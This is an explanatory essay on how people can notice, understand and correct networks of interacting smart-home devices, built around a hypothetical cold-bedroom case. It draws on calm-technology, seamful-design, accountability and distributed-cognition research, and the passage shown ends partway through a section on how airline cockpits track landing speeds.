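# Overseeing AI that acts through many devices with no single point of interaction

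## How a network of devices can act without any one agent deciding

Homes, office buildings and vehicles now contain many sensors, programs and machines that respond to one another's outputs. A device network is a set of such parts, often from several makers, whose linked actions produce an effect such as a warm room or a locked door. Researchers have worked on these networks for decades under names such as ubiquitous computing, the Internet of Things and ambient intelligence. Ambient intelligence, a term from the late 1990s, describes a room or building that adapts to its occupants without their operating anything. Homola and Patkos (2014), in *Different Types of Conflicting Knowledge in AmI Environments*, list the usual requirements: the computers are hidden in the surroundings, recognise the user and the situation, adapt to both, and act on the user's needs before being asked.

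A network that meets these requirements can be hard to oversee. Oversight means that a responsible person can notice what the network does, understand it, stop it and correct it. This is easier when there is one thing to look at, but in a device network a troubling behaviour may come from several parts whose makers have never heard of one another.

### Sensors, services, actuators and rules

A sensor measures temperature, movement, power use, or the state of a device, such as whether a switch is on. An actuator changes the physical world, as a heater, a lock or a motorised window does. Services are programs between the two that make decisions or provide information, often running on a company's computers far from the building. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (Chi, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) puts sensors, actuators and the home environment in one layer of its model and the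 rules in another. Rules read the sensors and command the actuators, which then change what the sensors read.

Most of these rules are trigger-action rules, which say "if this happens, do that". Many platforms add a condition. In the sequence that *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) describes, an event makes the rule eligible to run, the condition filters out cases where it should not, and the action sends a command. A hallway lamp might turn on when a sensor detects movement, but only if the sun has set. Triggers respond to change. In Home Assistant, a widely used home automation program, a trigger does not keep checking whether something is true, so a person who lies still for three hours sets off nothing. Some routines are simpler. *Knox* (2026), a design for safety guarantees in smart spaces, models the routines of products like Alexa and Google Home as fixed sequences of commands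 with no branches. A hub runs them at a set time, at a certain sensor value, or when a user starts them manually.

Devices generate other rules themselves. According to Google's help page *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, the thermostat derives changes to its heating schedule from the adjustments people make, and it can add energy-saving temperatures based on a phone's location or the thermostat's motion sensor. Depending on the setting, the owner approves each change or the thermostat applies it and sends a notification. Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule* describes an earlier version that at first used every adjustment to update its schedule, but later used only repeated patterns.

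Feedback loops can stabilise a network of devices or destabilise it. A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a target and switches the heater on or off, which changes the temperature it compares next, and this loop settles. Chi and colleagues describe an unstable loop, in which one rule turns the lights on below 30 lux and another turns them off above 50 lux. If the lamps are bright enough to lift the room past 50 lux, they can go on and off endlessly. People are part of these loops too. Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, analysed records from about 27,000 homes with smart thermostats, concentrating on people who live alone, and found that the average occupant changed the target by hand 0.9 times a day. If the thermostat learns its schedule, each of those changes helps set the temperature on a later day.

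### Messages, hubs and rooms

One device can send a message directly to another. Matter, a standard shared by many manufacturers, lets a user bind a thermostat to an occupancy sensor from a different maker. Dhayagude's article *Matter*, written for the chipmaker Espressif, explains that the thermostat then subscribes to the sensor and receives its reports over the local network, with no phone app or remote server in between.

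A shared hub works like a noticeboard. According to Home Assistant's *Events*, every change of state goes out as an event that any other part of the software can pick up. Actions produce further events. For example, a command to turn on a lamp creates one event, and the lamp turning on creates another. Parts can also share a single variable, such as whether the home is in "Home" or "Away" mode. An older Google post, *Say hello to Eco Temperatures*, reports that people set their thermostats to Away while at home to save energy. Because the setting applied to the whole house, cameras could turn on and lights could go off while they were there.

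Devices can also affect one another through the physical space they share. Marghalani and colleagues describe a flat with three sensible rules: a robot vacuum cleans on a schedule, movement in the entrance sets a flag for "someone is here", and that flag unlocks the front door during the day. If the vacuum drives past the motion sensor during the day, the door of an empty flat unlocks. This is a rule interaction, an effect that no single rule states. Part of the chain is physical, and no program has a record of that part. *TAPFixer* (2024), a tool that searches home automation for such faults, models nine physical channels, including temperature, light, smoke and sound, but assumes that no actuator can affect motion. Its model therefore leaves out the link between the vacuum and the lock.

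The three paths differ in how well anyone can trace them afterwards. When a script runs in Home Assistant, the events it triggers share a tag, so an owner can trace a change in a lamp back to the script. The tag doesn't carry over when one device affects another through the physical environment. If a heater warms the air and a temperature sensor then reports a higher reading, the report appears as a new event with no recorded link to the heater.

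### The cold bedroom

This example is hypothetical, but each of its parts resembles something in use. A house has a heat pump, a thermostat set to 20 °C, a motion sensor in the hallway, and an electricity tariff that lets a remote service interrupt the heating. With the heating off, the house loses 2 °C an hour, as a draughty house might on a cold evening.

At 15:00 the resident goes to bed for a nap. The hallway sensor detects no movement for two hours, so at 17:00 the thermostat lowers its target from 20 °C to 16 °C. In the same minute, the tariff service blocks the heat pump until 19:00. At 17:30 the resident wakes and walks down the hallway. The sensor detects the movement, and the thermostat raises its target back to 20 °C. The bedroom is at 19 °C, so the thermostat calls for heat, but the heat pump is still blocked. When the block ends at 19:00, the bedroom is at 16 °C. *TAPFixer* assumes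 that heating raises a room's temperature by 1 °C in 15 to 20 minutes. At that rate, the bedroom gets back to 20 °C between 20:00 and 20:20.

No part malfunctioned, and none calculated that an occupied bedroom should be kept cold. The thermostat's rule was to save energy after two hours without movement, and the tariff service's rule was to interrupt heat pumps at peak hours. Neither calculation included both the bedroom's temperature and the fact that someone was in it.

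The thermostat's error is common. Kane and Sharma cite measurements in which passive infrared sensors, the usual kind of motion sensor, detected people only 33 percent of the time when they were present, and falsely reported someone 3 percent of the time. When such a sensor detects no one, that is weak evidence that the house is empty. A longer delay would keep the heat on for more sleepers, but also for more empty rooms. The quick correction at 17:30 is also realistic, since Google tells owners that the home will always switch back to Home when its products sense activity.

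The block has real counterparts in Germany. They can last up to two hours and occur up to three times a day, according to Gorka's *What is an EVU block?*, a help page from the electricity supplier Ostrom. *Unterbrechungs und Steuerzeiten*, a timetable from the local grid operator Stadtwerke Elbtal, lists weekday interruptions for heat pumps, including one from 17:30 to 18:30, when many people come home.

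Changing one thing at a time does not single out the thermostat as the cause, even though its rule treated a sleeping resident as an absent one.

| Change to the example | Bedroom at 17:30 | Bedroom at 19:00 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 °C | 16 °C |
| The thermostat never lowers its target | 19 °C | 16 °C |
| The tariff service does not block heating | 19 °C | 20 °C |
| The thermostat heats the room to 22 °C before the block | 21 °C | 18 °C |
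| The resident goes to bed at 14:00 instead of 15:00 | 17 °C | 14 °C |

The lower target made no difference, because the block had already stopped the heat pump. If the resident had gone to bed an hour earlier, though, the same rule would have let the room cool from 16:00 and lose a further 2 °C. Whether a rule contributes to the harm can depend on how events happen to line up in time, which none of the rules describes.

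### Whose goal, who knew, who could have stopped it

The example raises the question of whose goal the cold bedroom was. Answering it requires goal attribution, which means explaining or predicting behaviour by identifying which system is acting and what it is trying to achieve. The energy-saving rule served the resident's wish for a lower bill, at least as the manufacturer imagined it. The block served the grid operator, and the resident accepted it in return for a cheaper tariff. Homola and Patkos warn against confusing a software agent's goals with its user's, even where the agent exists to help the user. They also classify conflicts between agents, including those caused by incompatible pictures of a situation or incompatible goals in it. From 17:30 the thermostat and the tariff service were in conflict, because the thermostat called for heat and the tariff service blocked it. During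 the half hour before that, the two agreed with each other but conflicted with what the person in bed wanted, so a program that looked only for disagreement between devices would have found nothing at 17:00.

Awareness means knowing that the network is acting, what it is doing and why, and here the resident would have had to gather those facts from separate places. A log like the one described in Google's *Learn more about Home/Away Assist* covers ten days of switches between Home and Away, with some of the reasons, and only the owner and people with full access can open it. A resident who found "Away, 17:00" in such a log would have a plausible but wrong explanation, because the block would be in the grid operator's timetable. The temperature on the thermostat's display may also mislead, since it applies only to the room where the thermostat hangs. *Unmasking the Role of Remote Sensors in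 Comfort, Energy and Demand Response* (2024) used data from homes with ecobee thermostats to study demand response, in which utilities cut or shift consumption at peak times. During these events, comfort in other rooms typically lasted 70 percent longer or 40 percent shorter than in the thermostat's own room.

The resident could have put a sensor in the bedroom, but the table suggests that this alone would not have prevented the problem. The thermostat's maker could have arranged to receive the block's timetable and heat the room in advance. Whoever set the terms of the block had the simplest remedy. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2023), changed those terms from January 2024. When their networks face overload, operators may now reduce a newly installed heat pump's power to 4.2 kilowatts but may not switch it off completely, and they must publish when and how they intervened.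 Under that rule, the bedroom would have had at least some heat. Verbraucherzentrale Rheinland-Pfalz's *Strompreisreduzierung für Wärmepumpen im Betrieb* (2026) explains that older installations with an agreed switch-off move to the new system only from 2029 unless their owners choose to switch sooner. The regulator also depends on others to carry out its orders. Bundesnetzagentur's *Proceedings over failure to implement network tariff reductions for electric vehicles* (2026) reports that two network operators were warned of fines because they had not properly introduced the tariffs belonging to the same reform.

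### Nothing to address

A user who is dissatisfied with a chatbot or a household robot has little doubt about where to object or intervene. They can type an objection into the chat window, or walk up to the robot and switch it off, though the chatbot's explanation may be false and the robot's switch may be hard to reach.

Crowley and Coutaz (2015), in *An Ecological View of Smart Home Technologies*, consider the home as a robot turned inside out, with the people inside it. They find the comparison useful for tasks such as keeping temperature and supplies steady, but they prefer to describe the home as an ecosystem of objects that provide services separately or together. Hildebrandt, in *Smart technologies*, distinguishes more sharply between a smart fridge, which may be an identifiable agent, and a home of interacting agents, which is "an environment rather than an agent". For Hildebrandt,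 the important question about such a home is whose control it facilitates.

The resident of the cold bedroom can raise the thermostat from 20 °C to 23 °C, but this has no effect before 19:00. People in discomfort try anyway, and they do so quickly. Kane and Sharma found that a manual change of 2 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1 °C) came after about 30 minutes on average, and one of 8 degrees Fahrenheit (about 4 °C) after about 15. Roughly a fifth of users made several further changes in a row, a habit the two researchers associate with the mistaken belief that a higher setting heats a room faster. A thermostat with a learned schedule could record these protests against the block as a preference for warm evenings.

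### Who put the network together

How much anyone could have foreseen depends partly on how the network came about. In a centrally designed network, such as the wired home automation of earlier decades, a technician installed the timers, sensors and control logic as one system. Crowley and Coutaz recall that these technicians usually knew little about what the inhabitants wanted, sometimes with comical results. Still, someone had a plan of the whole system and could search it for the fault.

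An owner-assembled network has no such plan. Marghalani and colleagues point out that residents, who are not trained administrators, add devices and rules from several vendors over time. Expertise only partly helps. *Learning about End-User Development for Smart Homes* (2015) reports that when the researchers tried their own system, physical problems with sensors were generally invisible. Solar-powered sensors, for example, failed after a few days of poor light. The paper also shows two programs that both change the state of the same lamp. The owner of such a home can at least read every rule, having chosen them all.

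Manufacturers can also change how a device works through remote updates. When Google separated its energy-saving temperatures from Away mode, the new software was to reach thermostats automatically within two weeks. The update removed a real nuisance, and Google chose when it would take effect. Repairs can be remote too. A notice on a Google help page asked owners to wait for a fix and not to reset their thermostats. In many homes, an installer designed the heating system, the owner added rules, and the manufacturers keep revising the software, so a bedroom that was warm last week may be cold today even if the resident changed nothing.

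People who design and study device networks hold four broad views of what to do about this. Advocates of calm technology want devices to stay in the background and draw attention only when needed, so the resident would hear about the block only if the room was about to get cold. Others want to keep people involved by showing the resident what the network senses and plans, and by leaving more of the choices to the resident. A third view, which grew out of research on ships and aircraft, treats people and devices together as the system to oversee. Its proponents would study how the sleeper, the thermostat and the grid operator passed information to one another, or failed to. The newest proposal is to put a single AI system, called a coordinating agent, in charge of many devices. The agent, usually built around a language model, would read the devices' state and command them, so the resident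 would again have something to ask.

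## Should devices stay in the background or keep people involved?

The case for keeping devices in the background comes largely from Mark Weiser, who headed the computer science laboratory at Xerox PARC. In *The Computer for the 21st Century*, Weiser (1991) proposed putting hundreds of computers in every room, an idea he called ubiquitous computing. He based that number on the things in an ordinary room that already carry information, such as wall notes, book spines, thermostats and clocks, and found that there could be more than 100 computers of the smallest size alone. Nobody can attend to hundreds of machines as they do to a desktop computer, so most of them would have to work unnoticed.

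Weiser attributed this disappearance more to psychology than to small hardware. People stop being aware of something once they have learned it well enough, as when a driver takes in a street sign without noticing that they are reading. He also gave the example of a car whose repair manual listed 22 electric motors and 25 solenoids (electromagnets that move a part), which start the engine, clean the windscreen and lock the doors. A driver would gain nothing by noticing each one. But a single manufacturer made those motors work together, and the manual shows where they are, whereas a home with devices from several makers has no such manual. Weiser conceded in passing that it might be impossible even to find all the computers in a room.

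### Centre and periphery

Weiser and his PARC colleague John Seely Brown turned the idea into a design principle in *The Coming Age of Calm Technology* (1996). In their account, many people first shared one computer, then each person had one, and in the coming era "many computers share each of us". If all of those computers demand attention, people have none left for anything else. Weiser and Brown call technology calm when it engages both the centre and the periphery of a person's attention and moves easily between the two.

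Weiser and Brown use "periphery" to mean whatever people are attuned to without attending to it explicitly. A driver listening to the radio ignores the engine but notices an unusual noise from it at once, so the driver must have been taking in the normal noise all along. Weiser and Brown consider the periphery useful because people can keep track of many more things there than at the centre of their attention, and because they can move something to the centre and take control of it when it seems wrong.

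Weiser and Brown's best-known example is the Dangling String, by the artist Natalie Jeremijenko. An eight-foot (2.4-metre) length of plastic hung from a small motor in the ceiling of an office hallway. The motor was connected to the computer network and twitched with each bit of data that went past. The string moved every few seconds when the network was quiet and whirled when it was busy, making a noise that carried to many offices. They say it drew attention at first because it was odd, but soon became part of the background. They call it fun and useful, but report no test of whether it changed how anyone worked.

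In the house with the cold bedroom, the equivalent might be a hallway lamp that glows orange while the heat pump can run and blue while the tariff service blocks it. The resident who gets up at 17:30 would see the blue light on the way to the thermostat and, if used to the lamp, wouldn't bother turning the target up to 23 °C.

### Routines that nobody remarks on

The string was a new object, but households already have many signals of their own. In *Unremarkable Computing*, Tolmie, Pycock and colleagues (2002) studied these signals in five homes. Over a year, one of the researchers took part in each household's daily life, typically for several weeks.

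In one home, a mother they call Christine gets ready at three o'clock to fetch her daughter from school. Her neighbour Louise knocks and walks on without waiting. Christine half opens the door without looking to see who is there, finishes what she was doing, and then catches up with Louise in the street. Neither finds this rude, and they have never discussed the arrangement. The knock means that Louise is leaving now, but only at that hour, on school days, between these two women.

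In another home, a translator called Lucie is working downstairs when an alarm clock goes off upstairs at 7:00. She shows no reaction, finishes her section of text, drinks her coffee, and then goes to the stairs to call the children. Tolmie and colleagues think she noticed the alarm, which was loud, but had no reason to remark on it because it was a routine part of the family's morning. They conclude that making a computer small or quiet is not the same as making it invisible in use. They suggest that examples like the Dangling String may not have helped, because readers can take them to be about perceiving faint signals.

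This supports Weiser's aim but also makes it harder to reach. A designer can choose a lamp's brightness but can't decide whether a household will make the lamp part of its bedtime routine. A system can even spoil a routine by trying to support it. Tolmie and colleagues warn that people who have to describe a routine while doing it are no longer simply doing it, as would happen if a thermostat required residents to register every nap.

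People do talk about failures, though. If the alarm hadn't rung at seven, Lucie's family would have talked about it, because they all know when it should ring. The resident of the cold bedroom has no such expectation of the heat pump at 17:00, when the tariff service blocks it. A heating system that has stopped for two hours may look and sound just like one that is idle between cycles.

### Rogers's case for proactive people

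Christine's front door also shows the main argument against leaving matters to machines. A sensor on the door could record the knock, but a program would need to know the school calendar and the habits of two families to understand what it meant. In *Moving on from Weiser's Vision of Calm Computing* (2006), Yvonne Rogers, then at Indiana University, argued that this kind of difficulty was holding back the whole field. She pointed to field studies of people ranging from Alzheimer's patients to busy professionals. What people did, and why, when and how they did it, varied so much that a computer could hardly predict what someone would want at a given moment. She expected systems that rely on such predictions to succeed only in highly constrained settings.

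Rogers also expected frequent errors. IBM's BlueEyes project, which tried to build computers that could read people's physical and emotional state, produced a television that turned itself on when someone in the room made eye contact with it. A person who looks up from a book and stares into space could turn on such a television by accident. People misread one another too, but Rogers thought machines would misread people considerably more often and people would be less forgiving of the machines' mistakes.

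Her third concern was that people who rely on their surroundings to remember, plan and decide may become worse at doing these things themselves. She raised this as a question and offered no measurements. In a house with automated heating, for example, someone who has never set the schedule may not know where to look when it goes wrong.

Speech and image recognition have improved greatly since 2006, so the objection about frequent errors is weaker than it was. The objection about variable context still holds when the machine doesn't receive the relevant facts. For example, a thermostat connected only to a hallway motion sensor has no direct evidence of whether anyone is in the bedroom, however good its software is.

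Rogers proposed to replace proactive computing, in which programs take the initiative on people's behalf, with "proactive people". Technology would engage people more actively in what they do instead of doing it for them. In the Ambient Wood project, children explored a woodland with devices that let them hear the sounds of biological processes and collect information. In RoomQuake, pupils in a classroom received readings from a simulated earthquake and turned them into models made of string and styrofoam balls. Rogers also wanted toolkits of sensors, motors and displays that teachers, doctors and other non-specialists could combine for themselves. The people who live with such a system should take part in setting it up, changing it and dismantling it.

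For the resident of the cold bedroom, this might mean a kit with a bedroom temperature sensor, a chart of the temperature and the heat pump's running times, and a simple way to write rules. The kit wouldn't help on the first evening, but after a few cold evenings the chart would show that heating stopped at 17:00 and resumed at 19:00. The resident could then write a rule to warm the bedroom before 17:00.

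The evidence for this programme comes mostly from games and lessons. Rogers reports that evaluations found better understanding and a strong sense of engagement, but she admits that many of the projects took a lot of equipment and researchers' time. Children spending an afternoon in a wood full of gadgets have a reason to pay attention to them, but heating runs all winter, and most people would rather think about something else. Rogers herself recommended focusing on particular fields, such as farming or environmental restoration, more than on the kind of everyday life Weiser described.

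### Seams

A less demanding way to involve people is to show them where a system's abilities end. A seam is a place where one device, service or coverage area ends and another begins, and seamful design makes some of these places visible so that people can take them into account. The idea goes back to Weiser himself. His slides for a talk, *Building Invisible Interfaces* (Weiser, 1994), list seamlessness among ideas with "deep problems", along with virtual reality and agents. Researchers in the British Equator collaboration later developed seamful design as a method.

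Mobile phones combine both approaches. A phone hides its switch from one mast to the next because callers rarely need to know about it, but it displays signal strength, which people use to decide where to stand or as an excuse to end a call. Equator's games made greater use of such limits. In Treasure, which Rogers describes, players had to move in and out of wireless coverage to collect gold tokens and then deposit them. In Can You See Me Now?, played in Sheffield in 2001, runners in the streets chased online players across a map. The runners' satellite positions were off by 12.4 metres on average and 106 metres at worst. By the second day, the runners had learned where reception was good, and they waited for players to enter those areas.

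The runners learned this by encountering the seam repeatedly and discussing it. A household might learn about a heating block the same way if the block came at the same hour every day, but less easily if its timing changed with the load on the grid.

A seamful display for the house would include a floor plan showing the area the motion sensor covers, so the resident could see that the bedroom lies outside it. Instead of "Away", it would read "No movement in the hallway since 15:00". It would also show that the thermostat can request heat but the tariff service determines whether the heat pump may run. The resident could see all this on any ordinary day, before a cold evening. But the seam between two companies is harder to display than a gap in radio coverage, because a phone can measure its own signal, while the thermostat would depend on the tariff service to supply the times when the heat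 pump is blocked.

### Intelligibility and accountability

Victoria Bellotti and Keith Edwards, also at Xerox PARC, argued in *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001) that a system must be able to defer to people because machines cannot sense or infer some human aspects of a situation. They used "intelligibility" to mean that a system that acts on what it infers can show its users what it knows, how it knows it and what it is doing about it. Accountability means that people cannot affect others invisibly through the system.

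They derive four principles from this:

- Tell users what the system can do and how it currently understands the situation.
- Give feedback, including what an action will do and what it has done.
- Disclose who is acting and what they are doing.
- Give users control over actions that affect them, especially where interests conflict.

One of the two discovered that PEPYS, a system at Xerox's European laboratory, had tracked her movements before she volunteered to use it. PEPYS recorded people's activities and made inferences about them, often wrong ones, without giving any feedback. In 1991, Weiser had praised automatic diaries as a benefit that needed no great advance in artificial intelligence, but he also warned that the same records could do real harm in the wrong hands.

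Bellotti and Edwards use the thermostat as an example of a device that people can understand. It shows the temperature it is trying to maintain, so if the room stays hot while the setting looks reasonable, the user can work out that something is wrong with the air conditioning. In the cold bedroom, the same reasoning leads to the wrong answer. At 17:30 the display shows a target of 20 °C, but the room is at 19 °C and getting colder. The resident would naturally conclude that the heat pump had broken down, but it is in working order and another company has stopped it.

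To be intelligible here, the thermostat would have to display something like "Heat requested, tariff block until 19:00". That is difficult when one component interprets the sensors and another acts on the result. Bellotti and Edwards objected to building systems from ready-made components in this way, because the acting component can't pass on the reasons for an inference to the user if it never receives them. A network of devices from several makers often has this structure.

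Under the principle of disclosure, the display would also show the grid operator's name. Bellotti and Edwards were thinking mainly of other users, such as colleagues who read one another's notes, but the principle applies at least as well to a company that switches off someone's heating. Under the principle of control, the resident might be able to override the decision, perhaps in return for paying the full price of electricity that evening.

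They anticipated the objection that all this would overwhelm people with warnings and questions. They answered that control depends on how easily people get the outcome they want, and that the system should involve them more when it is less certain.

| Doubt about what the user wants | Recommended design | Example in a heated house |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | Act, and make the action easy to correct | Lower the heating at the usual bedtime, with one tap to undo it |
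| Significant | Ask the user to confirm before acting | Ask before treating a quiet house as empty |
| No real basis for a guess | Offer choices | Let a new resident pick a schedule |

Kane and Sharma cite detection rates of 33 percent in an occupied space and 3 percent in an empty one, which can be used to estimate how often the thermostat would be wrong to treat the house as empty when its sensor detects nobody. Suppose the resident is at home on half of all afternoons, and take 100 readings from an occupied house and 100 from an empty one. The sensor will report nobody in 67 of the first hundred and 97 of the second, so 67 of the 164 reports of an empty house, or 41 percent, come from a house with someone in it. Two hours of such reports would be stronger evidence if their errors were independent, but a hallway sensor misses a person asleep in the bedroom every time, for the same reason.

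By this standard, the thermostat should have asked the resident before lowering its target at 17:00, but the resident was asleep. A loud question would have woken them and a silent message would have gone unanswered, so the designer would still have had to decide what the thermostat does when nobody replies. People may also trust a thermostat less if it often reports uncertainty, even if it is usually right.

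The tariff service would not have asked the resident, because it blocked the heat pump on a timetable without trying to infer what the resident wanted. Asking when in doubt prevents mistakes about people's wishes, but a service with a different purpose can act against those wishes while working as intended. Bellotti and Edwards's principle about conflicts of interest covers this case. It is probably harder to put into practice than asking when in doubt, because it requires a company to let its customers overrule it.

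### What Weiser wanted

Weiser's 1991 article follows a working mother called Sal through her day. When she begins to roll about in bed before waking, her alarm clock, which recognises only the words "yes" and "no", asks whether she wants coffee. She mumbles "yes" and wakes shortly afterwards to the smell of coffee.

In a deliberately rude conference paper, *The Broken Dream of Pervasive Sentient Ambient Calm Invisible Ubiquitous Computing*, Aylett and Quigley (2015) use the question about coffee to defend Weiser. They write that the systems Rogers attacks would infer a need for coffee and make it whether Sal wanted it or not. They think Rogers was wrong to apply the name "calm computing" to later work on machines that silently predict and serve people's needs. The scene also fits Bellotti and Edwards's advice, because restless rolling is a poor guide to whether someone wants coffee and the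 clock gets confirmation first.

Much of Weiser's other writing supports this defence. In *The World is Not a Desktop*, Weiser (1993) explains that a tool is invisible when people focus on the task rather than the tool, as a blind man with a cane feels the street rather than the cane. Invisibility in this sense has little to do with hiding machines or letting them make decisions. Weiser, Gold and Brown (1999) recalled wanting to focus more on connecting people with one another and less on connecting them with computers.

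Weiser made part of Rogers's argument fourteen years before she did. In *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?* (1992), he attacked the idea of a software assistant that watches its user and learns what the user needs. He objected that such an assistant lacks the human context of those needs, and that people muddle through without ever doing exactly the same thing twice. In *Open House* (1996), he described a debate at MIT with Nicholas Negroponte, who was promoting intelligent agents. An actor dressed as a butler introduced the speakers, and Weiser found him fun up to a point, but also distracting and intrusive.

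This defence has limits, because much of what the devices do in Sal's day happens without their asking her. Her windows display electronic trails of her neighbours' comings and goings, and the machines in her office start logging her in when she enters the building, though they finish only when she reaches her room. Weiser also wrote in his 1992 slides that an "anticipatory computer, that needs no commands" would be much better than an assistant, which is close to the proactive computing that Rogers rejects. In the same talk he admitted that a good butler is invisible too, and that an agent may be the better model for some jobs, such as filtering information. Rogers's criticism therefore applies mainly to the researchers who followed Weiser, but also to part of what Weiser wanted.

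The coffee is an easy case because one device proposes one action with an obvious result, and the person concerned is there to answer. If the thermostat had asked "Save energy?" at 15:00 and the sleepy resident had mumbled yes, that answer would have covered only the thermostat's own rule, not the block or a bedroom at 16 °C four hours later.

### From noticing to stopping

Weiser and Brown claim that people gain control of something by moving it from the edge of attention to the centre. Their engine example makes this plausible, because a driver who hears a strange noise can brake. Another of their examples is less convincing. A reader who feels vaguely tired and realises that awkward writing is the cause can look for a better book or accept the discomfort and read on. Accepting it may be calming, but it isn't oversight, because it doesn't stop or correct anything.

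The Dangling String has the same gap. Someone who sees it whirling learns that the network is busy, but not who is using it or for what, and can't use the string to slow the traffic. The resident learns a little more from the blue lamp, because it signals one known cause, but can't use it to turn the heat back on. The lamp also responds only to events its designer thought of, so it would stay orange if a robot vacuum set off the rules that unlock the front door.

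In his 1992 talk, Weiser compared two ways to warn a pilot of a collision. An agent would call out the danger and tell the pilot which way to turn. He preferred a continuous background display of the surrounding airspace, so that the pilot would no more fly into another aircraft than walk into a wall. This display could help the pilot act as well as stay aware, because the pilot has the controls and can see how to use them. But it works only if the pilot takes the information in, and even trained crews have missed failures that developed quietly in the background. People overseeing devices at home have no such training, and they can't monitor a display while they sleep.

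A quiet display that supports intervention needs to change early enough for someone to act, show what caused the change, and have a working control nearby. A lamp that turned blue at 14:30, before a block due at 17:00, would let the resident warm the bedroom before going to bed. An override button next to the lamp would also help at 17:30, if the tariff service accepted the command.

Weiser and Brown add that the individual, not the environment, must control what moves between the centre and the edge of attention. This is difficult in a home full of devices, because somebody, usually the manufacturer, has to decide in advance when the lamp changes colour. Aylett and Quigley doubt that companies have any reason to choose calm. Their example is the modern airport, which covers its walls with advertising and, they suspect, announces gates at the last moment so that passengers will keep shopping.

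### Dozens of devices and AI agents

Asking people to confirm every decision would interrupt them too often. Suppose that a home has 40 devices and each makes ten decisions a day. Confirming all 400 would mean answering a question about every two and a half minutes of a 16-hour waking day. Even if only the 2 percent of decisions that involved significant doubt needed confirmation, residents would face eight questions a day, or nearly 3,000 a year, and they may well start to tap "yes" without reading. Aylett and Quigley similarly point out that nobody can engage with twenty devices at once. After a time, residents may settle into management by exception, paying attention to a system only when something seems wrong.

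The two sides are closer in practice than their slogans make them sound. Bellotti and Edwards don't want devices to ask about every action, and Weiser and Brown want people to keep control. They disagree about what a device should do when it is uncertain and how much of its reasoning it should show before anyone asks.

Designers of AI agents have recently taken up the same problem. *Equanimity in HRI* (2026) proposes guidelines for household assistive robots based on calm technology, and observes that Weiser and Brown's principles have influenced mainstream products less than one might expect. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) shows how an AI system can fail to protect someone's attention when it doesn't know the person. When asked to pick out one author's important notifications, the language model Llama 3.3 suggested letting all of them through. The paper proposes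 a general model of the user, built from what the person does on a computer, that other programs can consult. This may well improve filtering, but it requires a machine to watch the person closely, and Weiser had named privacy as perhaps the key social problem of a world full of sensing computers.

*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to combine calm technology with agents. It describes software agents that carry out side tasks on a desktop computer, such as playing background music, while the user works on something else. Such a task may run for hours, but the user can spare it only a few seconds at a time. The user can delegate a goal in ordinary language, adjust the task with a button or slider, or check how it is going. To keep these three kinds of interaction connected, the system stores each task's goal, constraints, current state, available actions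 and history.

Their prototype, Orvlet, shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen, with its status and main control. The label becomes semi-transparent after three seconds without activity. If the agent needs information, a question appears at the edge without taking over the keyboard and stays until the user reads or dismisses it. This improves on the Dangling String because the label that shows a task's status also lets the user control the task.

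Jin and colleagues report no user study, and their demonstrations involve music, clocks, a countdown, share prices and the popularity of a software project, where missing a signal does little harm. They acknowledge unsolved problems. A small display that shows only the most frequently used controls may hide rare but necessary ones, such as the override for a heating block. Requests that are reasonable individually may arrive together. A system that learns from behaviour could also easily conclude that someone who ignores a notification prefers silence, which may not be true.

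Orvlet also relies on each label belonging to a task that the user delegated with a stated goal, which the house lacks. In the cold bedroom, one label could read "Saving energy" and another "Tariff block until 19:00". Both would be accurate and indicate normal operation. The resident would still have to work out that together they meant a cold bedroom, because nobody had set up a task to keep that room warm.

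## Treating people and devices as one system: lessons from cockpits and ships

Like the resident of the cold bedroom, airline crews and ships' navigators have to piece together partial facts from several sources, but they have cards, dials, set phrases and colleagues to help them. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, spent years watching how they do it. His approach, distributed cognition, studies remembering, computing and checking as work that people and tools do together.

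Psychologists usually ask how one person takes in, stores and transforms information. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) asks the same questions about a whole cockpit. This makes the process easier to study, because an observer can't look inside a pilot's head but can watch the pilot read a number from a card, say it aloud and mark it on a dial. *Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) proposes the same approach for studying people and computers generally. It argues that researchers should draw the boundary of a system around whatever works together in a process, wherever the parts are. The work may be spread across several people, across people and objects, or across time, as when a crew prepares something early that makes a later task easier.

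### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

A jet's wing is shaped for fast flight and can't carry the aircraft safely at landing speed. The crew therefore extends slats at the front of the wing and flaps at the back, in stages, as the aircraft slows down. Each stage has a minimum safe speed that depends on the aircraft's weight. An aircraft that flies too slowly for its wing setting can stall, abruptly losing lift and height, which is very dangerous near the ground. Crews can't extend everything early because the airflow at high speed strains the flaps, so they have to make each change at the right speed, which differs from flight to flight.

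Hutchins describes how crews do this in the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized airliner. His stylised account follows an airline's manual and also draws on his own training as a pilot and on more than 100 flights he observed from the cockpits of various airliners. He never saw a crew fail to work out and set the speeds, though he acknowledges that some crews do fail and sometimes make headlines.

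One pilot flies the aircraft while the other handles the radio, checklists and aircraft systems. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when both still have time, the second pilot reads the aircraft's weight from a display. If it is 121,600 pounds (about 55 tonnes), the second pilot finds the 122,000-pound card in a booklet and posts it where both can see it. The second pilot then reads out the speeds, and each pilot slides four small markers, called speed bugs, around the rim of their own airspeed dial. The first marker, at 227 knots, shows the minimum speed with slats and flaps retracted. The next two show the minimum speeds with the slats out (177 knots) and with the flaps also at 15 degrees (152 knots). The last shows the landing speed with the flaps at 40 degrees, which is 128 knots.

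About 10 to 15 minutes later the aircraft slows down, and the pointer on the dial moves towards the 227 marker. The flying pilot calls for the next setting, and the second pilot moves the handle. On the final approach, both confirm aloud that they have set and cross-checked the markers. At 500 feet the second pilot calls out the height, the speed relative to the target and the rate of descent. An orange marker inside the dial shows the target speed for this last stretch, and the second pilot calls out any deviation of more than 5 knots.

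| Step | Where the information is | Error the step can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Select and post the card | On the card, in view of both pilots | A wrong weight, if someone compares the card with the weight display |
| Read the speeds aloud and repeat them | In speech, for a moment, and in the pilots' memories | A number misheard, or read with its digits swapped |
| Set the markers | On the rim of each dial | A misplaced marker, if someone compares it with the card or the other dial |
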